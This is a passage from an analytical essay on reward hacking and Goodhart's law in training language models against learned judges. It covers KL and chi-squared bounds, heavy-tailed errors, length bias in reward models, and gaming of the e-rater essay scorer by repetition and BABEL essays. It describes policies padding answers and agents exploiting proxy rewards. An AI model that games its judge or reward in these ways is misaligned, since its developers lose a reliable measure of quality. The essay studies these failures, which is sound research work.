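The exact solution of the KL-regularized objective multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(\hat R(x,y)/\beta)$. If the judge's score is the cue score, the pressure is $\eta=1/\beta$, and the peak in the example corresponds to $\beta\approx0.62$. The value of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used would give $\eta=25$.

Such figures mean little without the scale of the scores, because multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. Lamparth and colleagues also conclude that two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies. In the example, if the padded answer scored 3 instead of 4, it would still rank first, but mean quality at $\eta=3$ would be 3.69 instead of 1.99. Tests of a judge's rankings cannot detect this difference.

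Most judges also respond to something besides the cue. If the score is a weighted cue plus a part that reflects content, $\hat R = w\,c+s$, the identity still applies to the total:

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}[q]=w\operatorname{Cov}(q,c)+\operatorname{Cov}(q,s)$$

A judge can thus keep improving the policy after one of its cues has stopped being a valid guide to quality, as long as the rest of its score compensates. A fairly small correction may be enough. If the judge in the example added half a point for every point of quality, the scores of the three answers would be 2, 4 and 4. Padded answers would then never become more common relative to informative ones, and mean quality would approach 3.99 as optimization pressure increased.

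Real training only approximates the exponential formula. Sampling a single token from the exact optimum would require summing over every possible continuation of the text so far, and Khalaf and colleagues point out that the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Reinforcement learning instead takes many small steps based on responses the policy writes. It can't reinforce a padded answer that the policy never writes, and it can reinforce others more than the formula would. The pressure $\eta$ is best seen as an idealized parameter with no exact counterpart in a training run.

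The result also depends on the optimizer. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so the size of the padded answer's lead has no effect. On the same three answers, best-of-16 reaches a mean quality of 3.94, well above the maximum for exponential reweighting at any pressure. But the padded answer still ranks first whenever it is sampled, and from about 360 samples onwards mean quality is below its starting value.

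### Why normal distributions never reverse

The outcome is entirely different if cue and quality follow a bivariate normal distribution, in which each has a bell curve and the relation between them is the same straight line everywhere. Measure both in standard deviations from their means and let their correlation be $r$. Then

$$q = r\,c+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise unrelated to the cue. Selecting on $c$ has no effect on $\varepsilon$ on average, so the expected quality of the selected response is $r$ times its expected cue score. For best-of-n, that is $r$ times the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution.

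Choosing the sample with the highest proxy score out of 16 raises the proxy by an expected 1.77 standard deviations and, for a weak cue with $r=0.3$, raises quality by 0.53. With 60,000 samples, the gains are about 4.3 and 1.3. The returns diminish and the gap between the two gains widens, but expected quality never falls. Exponential reweighting gives the same result because it shifts the mean of a normal distribution without changing the covariance.

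This safe case differs from the dangerous one in how quality behaves among responses with very high scores, which are rare in ordinary outputs. The initial correlation and validity don't reveal that difference. Optimization led to very poor answers in the padded-answer example even though the correlation began at 0.97, while a correlation of 0.3 remains safe under any amount of optimization if score and quality are jointly normal.

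Selection can also lower a correlation without doing any harm. Suppose a developer in the normal world keeps only the 10% of responses with the highest cue scores. Their mean quality is 0.53 standard deviations higher than that of the full set. But their cue scores vary less, while the noise in their quality is unchanged, so the correlation between cue score and quality drops from 0.30 to 0.13. Statisticians call this restriction of range. The slope of the regression line is still 0.3, so further selection would yield as much quality per point of score as before.

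In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe a similar case in which a teacher trains skills that help students on two tests. Scores on both may rise, but the correlation between them will probably fall because the students now differ less in the skill that the tests share. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the overall outcome need not be worse. When the correlation between a cue and quality falls, there is reason to measure quality again, and to stop optimizing the cue if the correlation is negative.

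### What a correlation can guarantee

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) worked out how much improvement an initial correlation can guarantee when nothing else is known about the distribution. They call a score an *r*-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is $r>0$ over the behaviour of a base policy. For a language model, that behaviour is its ordinary responses. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy.

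Earlier definitions were stricter about proxies. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) consider a robot that chooses which rooms to clean, and call a proxy hackable if it ranks any two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the true reward. Suppose three rooms have true values of 3, 2 and 2, and a proxy assigns them 5, 2 and 2. The proxy ranks the single rooms correctly, but it ranks the first room alone above the other two together (5 to 4), while the true reward ranks it below them (3 to 4), so the proxy is hackable. Laidlaw and colleagues object that by this standard almost no proxy is safe unless it is a rescaled copy of the true reward.

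Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold also leaves out some wasted or harmful optimization. In the three-answer example, mean quality starts to fall at $\eta=1.6$ but drops below the base policy's 2.80 only at about $\eta=2.5$. Laidlaw and colleagues don't count optimization between these two points as reward hacking, but Khalaf and colleagues do, because they say hacking begins when mean quality peaks.

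The guarantee uses the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far a policy $\pi$ has moved:

$$\chi^2=\sum_y\frac{(\pi(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

With $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_c$ for the standard deviations of quality and proxy under the base policy, the bound on the change in quality is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[q]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[q]}{\sigma_q}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[c]}{\sigma_c}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

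It holds for any policy that produces only responses the base policy could also have produced. The proof is short. Rescale quality and proxy to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and call the results $Z_q$ and $Z_c$. The part of the proxy that quality does not account for is $D=Z_c-rZ_q$. Under the base policy, $D$ has mean 0 and variance $1+r^2-2r^2=1-r^2$. Its mean under the new policy is

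$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[D]=\sum_y \sqrt{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,D(y)\cdot\frac{\pi(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\sqrt{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}}\;\le\;\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$$

where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the sizes of its two factors. Since $rZ_q=Z_c-D$, taking means under the new policy and dividing by $r$ gives the bound.

For the three answers, the bound guarantees a quality gain of at least 0.40 standard deviations at $\eta=1$, and the true gain is 0.46. At $\eta=3$, the bound allows a loss of up to 0.83, and the true loss is 0.82, so this example nearly reaches the worst case. The bound is much looser in the normal case. For best-of-16 with $r=0.3$, it allows a loss of up to 2.7 standard deviations, but quality rises by 0.53. Both results are correct, and they differ because the bound uses only the correlation.

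The bound guarantees almost nothing for weak judges. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also limits the proxy's own gain to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so the bound is positive only if the policy achieves at least a share $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of the largest proxy gain possible at that distance. That share is 25% for $r=0.97$ and 94% for $r=0.35$, the rough estimate reached earlier for the reward model of Singhal and colleagues.

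Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that developers should penalize chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence. At $\eta=3$ in the example, a padded answer is 485 times likelier than it was under the reference policy. KL divergence uses the logarithm of that ratio, about 6, and totals only 3.0 nats. Chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself and totals 235. The chi-squared penalty therefore falls hardest on responses that were rare under the reference policy, for which the original correlation is least informative.

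They tested this in five environments, including language-model training with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. In all five, the two rewards correlated under the base policy, but optimizing the proxy without a penalty pushed the true reward below its starting value. For the language model, it fell from 16.37 to 9.16. With a KL penalty it rose to 16.81, and with a chi-squared penalty to 16.94, a difference smaller than the spread between KL training runs. These results use the best penalty strength of each kind, which a developer could not identify as reliably without access to the true reward. They support using a penalty much more strongly than they support choosing one kind over the other.

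### Correlations before and after training

Several of those environments come from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in an Atari game and in simulators of traffic, epidemic policy and blood-glucose control. For five of the nine, stronger optimization of the proxy lowered the true reward. In one traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and the true objective was mainly short commutes. Small networks learned to let a car merge onto the highway with little disruption. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down, which left the stopped car's passengers waiting indefinitely.

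Pan and colleagues tested whether hacking happens only when the proxy is poor to begin with. They computed the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each agent, once at a checkpoint from the first 1% of training and once at the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower after training but generally still high, and hacking still occurred. The correlation was negative only for average speed at the highway merge, where hacking was worst.

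Under the covariance identity, quality falls only while the covariance is negative, so a positive correlation in a policy that has already gone wrong seems to contradict it. The correlation is probably positive because runs of the same policy differ mostly by luck. Light traffic, for example, improves both speed and commute times under any policy. Correlations within a policy do not measure the damage, which lies in the difference between policies. Pooling a language model's responses to easy and hard prompts can create the same problem. Thirty runs are also too few to include many rare events.

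The change in behaviour was often sudden. Pan and colleagues observed four cases in which a somewhat larger network adopted a qualitatively different strategy and the true reward dropped sharply. The three-answer example shows a mild form of this, with padded answers rising from 1.2% of the output at $\eta=1$ to 48.5% at $\eta=3$. A team that extrapolated from the early part of either curve would have expected further improvement.

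### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy as quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding a threshold shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as the threshold rises. The paper proves that if the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high mean score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with essentially no gain in quality.

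The KL penalty fails here because rare, extreme errors can raise the mean score a lot with little KL divergence. Suppose the error exceeds a large value $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion responses. A policy that produces them once in 100,000 responses raises its mean score by at least 10 points. The KL divergence is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which it increased, $10^{-5}\times\ln(10^{7})$, or 0.00016 nats. Average quality hardly changes, since 99,999 responses in 100,000 are the same as before. If the error instead has a light tail, exceeding $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, the same change produces a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

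By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, mean quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that quality has no upper limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure is decisive. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

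The evidence from actual reward models is fairly reassuring about heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that the distributions looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored too highly. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. However, both models are now old and small, and a judge with an unbounded score could behave differently.

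Light tails are also not enough by themselves. The cue scores in the three-answer example never exceed 4, so the error has no tail, yet optimization still ruined the output. The example lacks independence between error and quality, because the judge overrates the worst answers most. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. It fails for length whenever the words that raise the score also make the answer worse.

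### The four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways that optimizing a measure breaks its relation to the goal, and the examples above help show how they differ.

Regressional Goodhart occurs in the normal world. It is the winner's curse, in which the chosen response turns out worse than its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The players will be better than average, but not as good as their height implies. No imperfect measure can avoid this effect. A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, suggests that this is only the ordinary error of an imperfect correlation and not really what Goodhart's law is about. That view has some merit, because regressional Goodhart alone never makes more optimization harmful.

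The three-answer example illustrates extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves the policy into a range where the cue relates to quality differently than before. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes. The judge may have learned a simplified relation that was accurate enough on ordinary data, or the relation itself may change beyond some point, as the link between wind speed and height does above a certain layer of the atmosphere. The affected range can be small. Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and constructed a proxy that equalled the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher proxy meant a lower true reward. As n increased, best-of-n first improved the true reward and then reduced it. Even when the proxy and true reward disagreed on only the top 5% of responses, a well-tuned soft best-of-n did about 10% better than ordinary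 best-of-n from roughly 50 samples onwards.

Causal Goodhart depends on why a cue correlates with quality. Gao and colleagues describe a case in which length correlates with quality only because informative answers tend to be both long and good. Reweighting existing answers still favours the informative ones as long as this correlation holds, but a model that learns to lengthen its answers directly can break it.

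Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent that has its own goals and responds to the measure. The usual example is a possibly apocryphal story that a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India led people to breed cobras. The covariance identity takes the reference policy as given, but a model that predicted how the judge would score it could make overrated responses common before optimization began. Gao and colleagues did not expect this in their 2022 experiments because their models were not capable enough to pursue a strategy, and they warned that their results might not apply to models that are.

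## When producing the cue also produces quality

Length and quality can correlate for different reasons, and the reason determines what happens when a producer (the person or model writing the answers) starts adding length to get a higher score.

Length and quality may have a common cause. A lawyer who knows tax law well writes longer and more accurate answers because she knows more of the exceptions. Longer answers may also be better because the extra words hold information that the reader can use. A cue can also correlate with quality because of a convention. Lawyers learn to cite statutes in a set format, so readers take the format as a mark of legal training.

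In the diagrams below, an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first changes the second. When the producer sets the cue directly, the arrows into the cue disappear and the arrows out of it remain.

| Reason for the correlation | Ordinary answers | Producer sets the cue directly |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | length ← knowledge → accuracy | producer → length; knowledge → accuracy |
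| Carrier | length → information → usefulness | producer → length → information → usefulness |
| Convention | competence → format ← shared norm | producer → format; competence stays as it was |

When length and accuracy share a common cause, making answers longer does not make them more accurate. When length is a carrier of information, longer answers are better only if the writer has more to say, because padding adds length without information. When the cue is a convention, anyone can copy the format, and quality improves only because readers can navigate a familiar layout more easily. A convention can also lose its value as a cue if enough outsiders adopt it, even if nobody's competence changes.

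Data on ordinary answers may not show whether length itself improves accuracy or knowledge increases both. Suppose that knowledge adds equally to length and accuracy, that each also has independent noise with the same variance as knowledge's contribution, and that everything is normally distributed. Length and accuracy then correlate at 0.5. If length instead contributes to accuracy directly, the right amount of noise produces the same joint distribution. But lengthening every answer by one standard deviation raises accuracy by half a standard deviation if length contributes directly, and has no effect on accuracy if knowledge increases both.

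Picking the longest of several existing answers would improve accuracy equally whether length causes accuracy or only correlates with it. The two cases differ only when training lengthens answers directly, because this improves accuracy only if length causes it. When length only correlates with accuracy, the failure is the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

### Gaming and improvement

Strategic classification is the branch of machine learning that studies decision rules whose subjects know and adapt to them. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use the example of a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who learn of this contribute more. The company ends up with better engineers if contributing builds skill, but if skilled people merely tend to contribute more,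 the extra contributions don't improve anyone's skill.

Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule $f$ incentivizes as

$$I(f)=\mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{adapted}}]-\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

Here $Y$ is the quality that matters, such as engineering skill. $Y_{\text{adapted}}$ is what it would be after each person made the changes that benefit them most under the rule, taking into account the effort and expense of making them. The rule incentivizes improvement if $I(f)$ is positive and gaming otherwise. Because $I(f)$ is an average, it can be positive even if most applicants only polish their CVs, as long as a few learn a lot.

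A judge need not reward only the causes of quality, because rewarding a symptom can also lead to real improvement. In one of their examples, put here in terms of job applicants, practice raises skill and skill raises a test score, which is all the employer looks at. Applicants can practise, or they can inflate the score directly. If practice does nothing to make inflation easier, they just inflate the score. But if doing both together takes less effort than doing each separately, the best response might be to raise the score by 1 unit and practice by 0.5, which also raises skill by 0.5.

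When a language model can most easily lengthen an answer by adding relevant facts, a crude reward for length may produce better answers. The same reward will produce padding on questions where the model has no more relevant facts to add.

Miller and colleagues also prove that a procedure that could find a rule with positive $I(f)$ whenever one exists could also determine which way the arrows in a causal graph point. Observational data generally can't reveal this, but experiments can. So a developer can't establish that a cue is safe to reward just by measuring its validity on ordinary outputs, however many there are. The necessary experiment is easy to run on language models, since the developer can have the model lengthen a set of answers and check whether they got better. But this tests only one way of adding length, and training may produce others.

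### What it costs to raise a cue

In *Animal Signals* (2003), John Maynard Smith and David Harper distinguish cues from signals. A cue is any feature of the world that an animal can use as a guide to action. A signal is a structure or behaviour that evolved because of its effect on others, and it works because their response evolved too. The carbon dioxide in mammals' breath is a cue that mosquitoes use to find them, since mammals exhale it for reasons unrelated to mosquitoes. A peacock's tail is a signal because it evolved through its effect on peahens.

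The length of an ordinary answer is mostly a cue in this sense. Training against a judge that rewards length makes it more like a signal, since the extra words are there because of their effect on the judge. But animals that respond to a worthless signal tend to leave fewer offspring, so the response weakens over generations. A reward model with fixed weights does not adapt this way and gives the same reward for the same padding at every training step.

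Signals can remain informative if they take more effort for those who lack the quality. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) traces this condition to the economist Michael Spence's work from 1973. Specifically, the better the producer, the less extra effort it must take to raise the signal a little further. Suppose a page of relevant case law takes an expert 10 minutes to write and a novice 60, while a page of padding takes either of them 5. If the page of case law earns a reward worth 30 minutes of effort, only the expert will write it. If the reward is worth 90 minutes, the novice will write it too, but the judge can restore the difference by asking for two pages, which take the expert 20 minutes and the novice 120. No amount of padding can separate the two, because it takes them both the same time. A novice who spends an hour looking up case law also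 learns some law.

The risk of detection can also make gaming less attractive. In the model in *Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement* (2024), applicants choose between faking a qualification and acquiring it, and their choice depends heavily on how likely the decision-maker is to detect faking.

Padding takes human writers time, so it is harder to produce when they have less of it. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman combined data from College Board reports with data from his own assessments at MIT. Length accounted for 40–60% of the variance in scores when students had 25 minutes, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours. He attributes the strong correlation to students having to write quickly on subjects they had barely thought about. The pattern also fits a signalling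 account, since filling three pages in 25 minutes takes fluency and some ideas, while almost anyone can do it in three days. But the assessments differed in more than time, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A language model in training is much more like the student with 72 hours. Extra tokens take computing time, but the developer pays for that, and it affects training only if someone builds it into the objective. A KL penalty does penalize changes to the distribution of answers, but not by much. At the usual $\beta=0.04$, padding that moves raters from an even split to a 55% preference gains enough reward to offset the penalty for becoming 100 times more likely.

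Facts that the model hasn't learned can be far harder to elicit. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a correct statement only if the policy sometimes writes it, so some missing facts may never appear however long the model trains, while it can pad its answer to any question. Where the model lacks the relevant facts, the difference in effort that could keep length informative for human writers therefore largely disappears.

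### Heuristics in hostile environments

In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher Kim Sterelny objected to fast and frugal heuristics on similar grounds. He argued that they suit environments in which nobody has an interest in corrupting the cues, but are fragile among predators, prey and rivals that hide or bluff. For example, females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of other species and eat the males that respond. The flash pattern is a simple and usually valid cue, but a predator can easily exploit a male that relies on it alone. Sterelny's remedy is to track important things through several different cues, so that corrupting one is not enough.

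Bullock and Todd argue in *Made to Measure* (1999) that a mechanism should be judged in its "proper environment", the one to which evolution or learning adapted it. Deep-sea animals can burst at the surface, but that doesn't make them badly designed. Average accuracy is also the wrong standard, because some errors do more harm than others. A peahen that accepts a poor mate loses more than one that overlooks a good one. A heuristic that evolved among deceivers could therefore be simple and still avoid the most harmful deceptions, for example by relying on one cue that is hard to fake. Using more cues doesn't help if they are all easy to fake, so a judge that rewards length, headings and a confident tone is not necessarily safer than one that rewards length alone.

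This reply works better for animals than for AI judges. A reward model's proper environment is the set of responses its developers trained it on, and a good fit to those responses does not protect the developers once optimization has changed them. Sterelny's advice is more useful here if at least one of the cues is hard to fake, such as whether the code in a response runs and passes a hidden test.

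In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth goes further and objects to maximizing any fixed proxy for a long time. Neth uses "proxy" for two different things. A subset proxy measures some of what matters and ignores the rest, as a count of the relevant facts in an answer would. A correlated proxy measures something else that happens to go with quality. Length is a proxy of this kind when knowledge makes answers both longer and better. The word "proxy" is accurate in both cases, but readers can't tell from it which kind of failure to expect.

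In Neth's main example, the true value is the sum of two goods, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, and limited resources restrict the attainable combinations to $2^x+2^y\le 20$. Someone who uses happiness as the proxy and maximizes it alone ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This is a loss if they started with 3 of each, for a total of 6, but a small gain if they started with 2 of each, for a total of 4. Neth shows that maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than they were at the start if a condition called Actual Balance holds. The condition is that something the proxy omits starts above its minimum, and that letting it fall to the minimum would leave things worse than at the start, whatever else improved.

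Training can stop before nothing is left to trade away, which answers Neth. Neth accepts that a proxy can be "locally valid", meaning that raising it also raises true value near the starting point, and suggests stopping when true value starts to fall. A developer needs a gold score to notice that decline.

### How much weight to give a cue that producers can manipulate

Instead of maximizing a cue or ignoring it, a judge can give it less weight. Frankel and Kartik worked out how much less in a simple model. Each producer has a natural level $\eta$ of the cue, which is what the judge wants to know, and a gaming ability $\gamma$. The judge sees only

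$$x=\eta+m\beta\gamma$$

where $\beta$ is the weight that the judge gives to $x$ and $m$ is how easy the cue is to manipulate. The more weight the cue gets, the more producers inflate it. The judge estimates $\eta$ as $\beta x$ plus a constant. If $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are uncorrelated and both have a variance of 1, and the constant is the best one for the chosen weight, the average squared error is

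$$L=(1-\beta)^2+m^2\beta^4$$

The first term is the error from giving too little weight to real differences between producers, and the second is the error from rewarding differences in gaming ability. The weights for $m=1$ below come from Frankel and Kartik, and the other figures follow from the same formulas.

| Judge's policy | Weight ($m=1$) | Error | Weight ($m=10$) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
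| Ignore the cue | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Use the weight that was right before anyone gamed it | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 100 |
| Re-estimate the weight until it settles | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Commit to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

With $m=1$, a judge who trusts the cue as if nobody gamed it does no better than one who ignores it. Re-estimating the weight on the inflated data lowers it, which reduces the inflation, and repeated re-estimation settles the weight at 0.68. A somewhat lower weight is even better, because 0.68 is already optimal for the existing data, so a small reduction does almost no direct harm, while the reduced gaming makes the data more informative.

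The lower weight is hard to maintain. Once the judge uses 0.59, a new regression gives 0.74 because the data now contain less gaming. An analyst would conclude that the judge underuses the cue, but raising the weight would bring the gaming back. Developers who repeatedly retrain a reward model on the latest policy's outputs face a similar problem. Frankel and Kartik's result suggests that they should give length less weight than the new data seem to justify.

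The best weight on a cue approaches zero as the cue becomes very easy to manipulate. With $m=10$, even the best policy removes less than a quarter of the error from ignoring the cue, and the naive policy's error is a hundred times as large as the error from ignoring it. Padding by a language model is probably closer to $m=10$ than to $m=1$.

The model fits a leaderboard with many competing developers better than the training of a single policy, because the loss of information comes from differences in gaming ability. If all producers inflated the cue by the same amount, the judge could subtract it. The model also treats inflation as pure gaming. If some of the added length carries information, a higher weight on length is justified.

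### Automated essay scoring

Testing organizations ran into these problems when grading essays by computer, long before anyone trained a language model against a reward model. Ellis Page, who started Project Essay Grade in the 1960s, called the qualities that graders care about "trins", short for intrinsic variables, and the measurable stand-ins for them "proxes". The proportion of uncommon words, for example, was a prox for the quality of a student's vocabulary. For the first trial, at least four teachers judged each of 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12, and Page's team looked for proxes that would predict the ratings. A reward model learns from human judgements in much the same way, except that nobody chooses its proxes by hand.

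Agreement between human graders was not a high standard to match. Education Week (1995) reported that, according to Page and a co-author, the scores of two human judges typically correlate at only 0.50 to 0.60. Perelman quotes Yigal Attali and Jill Burstein, who worked on e-rater, the scoring program of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), as acknowledging that a program that considered only length could agree with human graders almost as well as the graders agree with each other. They added, "Clearly, such a system is not valid". Perelman argues that e-rater had much the same problem. It measured organization by the number of elements such as main points and conclusions, and development by their average length in words. Two ETS researchers later found that these measures tracked word count so closely that it could replace both.

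On ordinary essays, e-rater still did well. In a study of the GRE, the American graduate admissions test, Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani (2010) found that scores from a general version of the program correlated at 0.79 with a human grader's scores on essays about a general issue, while two human graders' scores correlated at 0.74. On essays analysing an argument, the program's correlation was slightly lower than the humans', at 0.76 against 0.79. Very long essays were often excellent. ETS raised its limit for automated scoring from 800 words to 1,000 after an evaluation found that 74% of the argument essays between those lengths had received the top score.

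In *Stumping e-rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) tested what happens when writers try to exploit such a scorer. They invited writing experts to trick the program and told them how it worked, including which cue words it looked for. They asked each writer for two essays on each of two prompts, one that e-rater would overrate and one that it would underrate. Twenty-seven people, including students, linguistics professors and ETS's own assessment specialists, wrote 63 essays. Two trained readers who did not know the writers' aims scored the essays on the usual six-point scale.

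E-rater overrated 26 of the 30 essays that writers expected it to overrate, eight of them by at least two points and six by only half a point. The most effective trick was to repeat paragraphs several times, either verbatim or with a few words changed. Rambling and faulty logic also worked if the writer used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. The two readers' scores for the full set of essays correlated at 0.82, but e-rater's correlated with theirs at only 0.42 and 0.37.

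These correlations can't be compared directly with the later GRE figures, because the program had changed and the writers were trying to create disagreement in both directions. Luck also accounts for part of the 87% success rate, since e-rater would have scored some essays too high anyway. But the writers had only a description of the program and saw no scores as they wrote, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning gets a score for every response. The writers also found it harder to make e-rater underrate an essay than overrate one. Of the 24 essays they expected it to underrate, only 10 received a lower score than the readers gave.

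Powers and colleagues note that later versions of e-rater flag repetitive essays and send them to human graders. Perelman then exposed another weakness with the BABEL Generator, a program that writes incoherent essays full of features that automated scorers reward. According to *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, these essays earned high scores from several systems. In 2018, ETS researchers reported a filter that could identify BABEL essays, which made this trick harder to use, as the earlier flag had done for repetition.

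Real test takers may also have been gaming the program. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012) found that e-rater scored GRE issue essays from China as much as 0.60 standard deviations higher than human graders did. TOEFL Resources' *A few more e-rater notes* quotes ETS's possible explanation that some coaching schools in mainland China have students memorize large chunks of well-written text. Human graders may mark such text down if they recognize it, but e-rater rewards it.

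Partly because of these differences, ETS decided to use e-rater only to check a human grader. If the two scores are within half a point, the human score stands. Otherwise a second person grades the essay, and the final score is the average of the two human scores. Ramineni and colleagues expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need more than one human score, so this saves less than full automation would. But a student who fools e-rater gains no points directly and at most avoids a second human reading.

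## Length: what it tells in ordinary answers and what training does to it

Length also predicts quality in texts that aren't written for a grader. In *Size Matters*, Blumenstock (2008) used word count alone to identify Wikipedia's "featured" articles, which volunteers select through extensive peer review. He took all the featured articles and 9,513 random ones, and classified any article over 2,000 words as featured. This rule was right 96.3% of the time, and more sophisticated methods did only marginally better. His conference abstract reports that word count significantly outperformed the more complex quality measures in earlier research.

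That accuracy partly reflects the mix of articles. Only about one in seven was featured, so calling every article ordinary would have been right 86% of the time, and many of the ordinary articles were very short. *Identifying Featured Articles in Wikipedia* (Lipka and Stein, 2010) repeated the test with equal numbers of featured and ordinary articles, all longer than 800 words. Word count was right 79% of the time for biology and 89% for history. A classifier based on three-character sequences, which reflect writing style, reached 96% and 92%. Word count did worst near the threshold. Among history articles of 1,500 to 2,500 words, a word-count classifier trained on biology articles identified none of the featured ones.

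Blumenstock wrote that "we can only conclude that long articles are featured, and featured articles are long". Wikipedia requires featured articles to be comprehensive, which takes words, so length partly reflects quality here. Length separates stubs from full articles very well but is much less useful for choosing between two full articles.

### How often the longer answer is the preferred one

The link is much weaker in preference data. Singhal and colleagues used three datasets of answer pairs, including WebGPT and Stack. In WebGPT, human raters preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time. Stack consists of technical answers from the Stack Exchange forums and counts the one with more upvotes as better, which was the longer answer 59.6% of the time.

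It was highest, at 63.1%, in RLCD, where a language model wrote both answers and no person chose between them. The prompt for the worse answer included an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs". Length here indicates which prompt the model received, so it tracks quality only to the extent that the prompts did.

The correlation between length and reward can also change sign with the goal. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness instead of helpfulness, and its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, probably because a short refusal is often harmless. A policy trained on that score alone did not start giving longer answers, although its answers eventually became strange in other ways.

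Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the right length depends on the question. They expect a request to explain something "like I'm five" to call for detail, and a question about what makes garlic spicy to need only a direct answer. In a sample of answers from online forums on baking, cooking, academia and legal advice, the correlation between length and human ratings varied by forum. A judge that gives length the same weight everywhere will therefore overweight it on some questions and underweight it on others.

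They also measured how strongly length affects a reward model by lengthening the preferred answer and shortening the rejected one, then doing the reverse, and comparing the model's accuracy on the two versions. An ordinary reward model was consistently more sensitive to these changes than one built to ignore length. A third model, which learned from each prompt how much weight to give length, followed the human pattern across forums most closely.

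On WebGPT, this adaptive model matched the human choice in 63.2% of pairs, compared with 62.2% for the ordinary model. Two models trained to suppress length on every prompt scored 59.1% and 57.9%. The adaptive model's gain is small, but the losses from suppressing length everywhere suggest that some of length's influence is legitimate, at least if the human choices are a fair measure of quality.

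### How much reward models overuse length

Singhal and colleagues' correlations between score and length, measured among eight answers to the same prompt, are easier to compare with the validities above after conversion into pairwise agreement. If score and length are jointly normal with correlation $r$, the longer of two answers gets the higher score with probability

$$P=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

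| Dataset | Label favours the longer answer | Reward model matches the label | Correlation of score and length | Score favours the longer answer (converted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 76% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 69% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 73% |

The reward models favoured the longer answer 9 to 20 percentage points more often than the labels did. This gap overstates their error, because the labels are noisy and noise moves a measured validity towards 50%. If a quarter of WebGPT's labels were wrong at random, the true validity of length would be 61.4%.

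The earlier check for overweighting is a fairer standard because it allows a less accurate judge to depend more on length. It gives a warranted correlation of about 0.5 on Stack and RLCD, as on WebGPT, which converts to agreement in about 67% of pairs. By that standard, the Stack model barely overused length, while the RLCD and WebGPT models clearly did. Random label noise has little effect on this calculation because it shrinks both correlations by a similar factor.

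As with the earlier estimate for WebGPT, the two sets of figures come from different answers. Human users wrote the answers in Stack, for instance, while a language model wrote the eight samples, and length may be a better guide in one set of answers than in the other.

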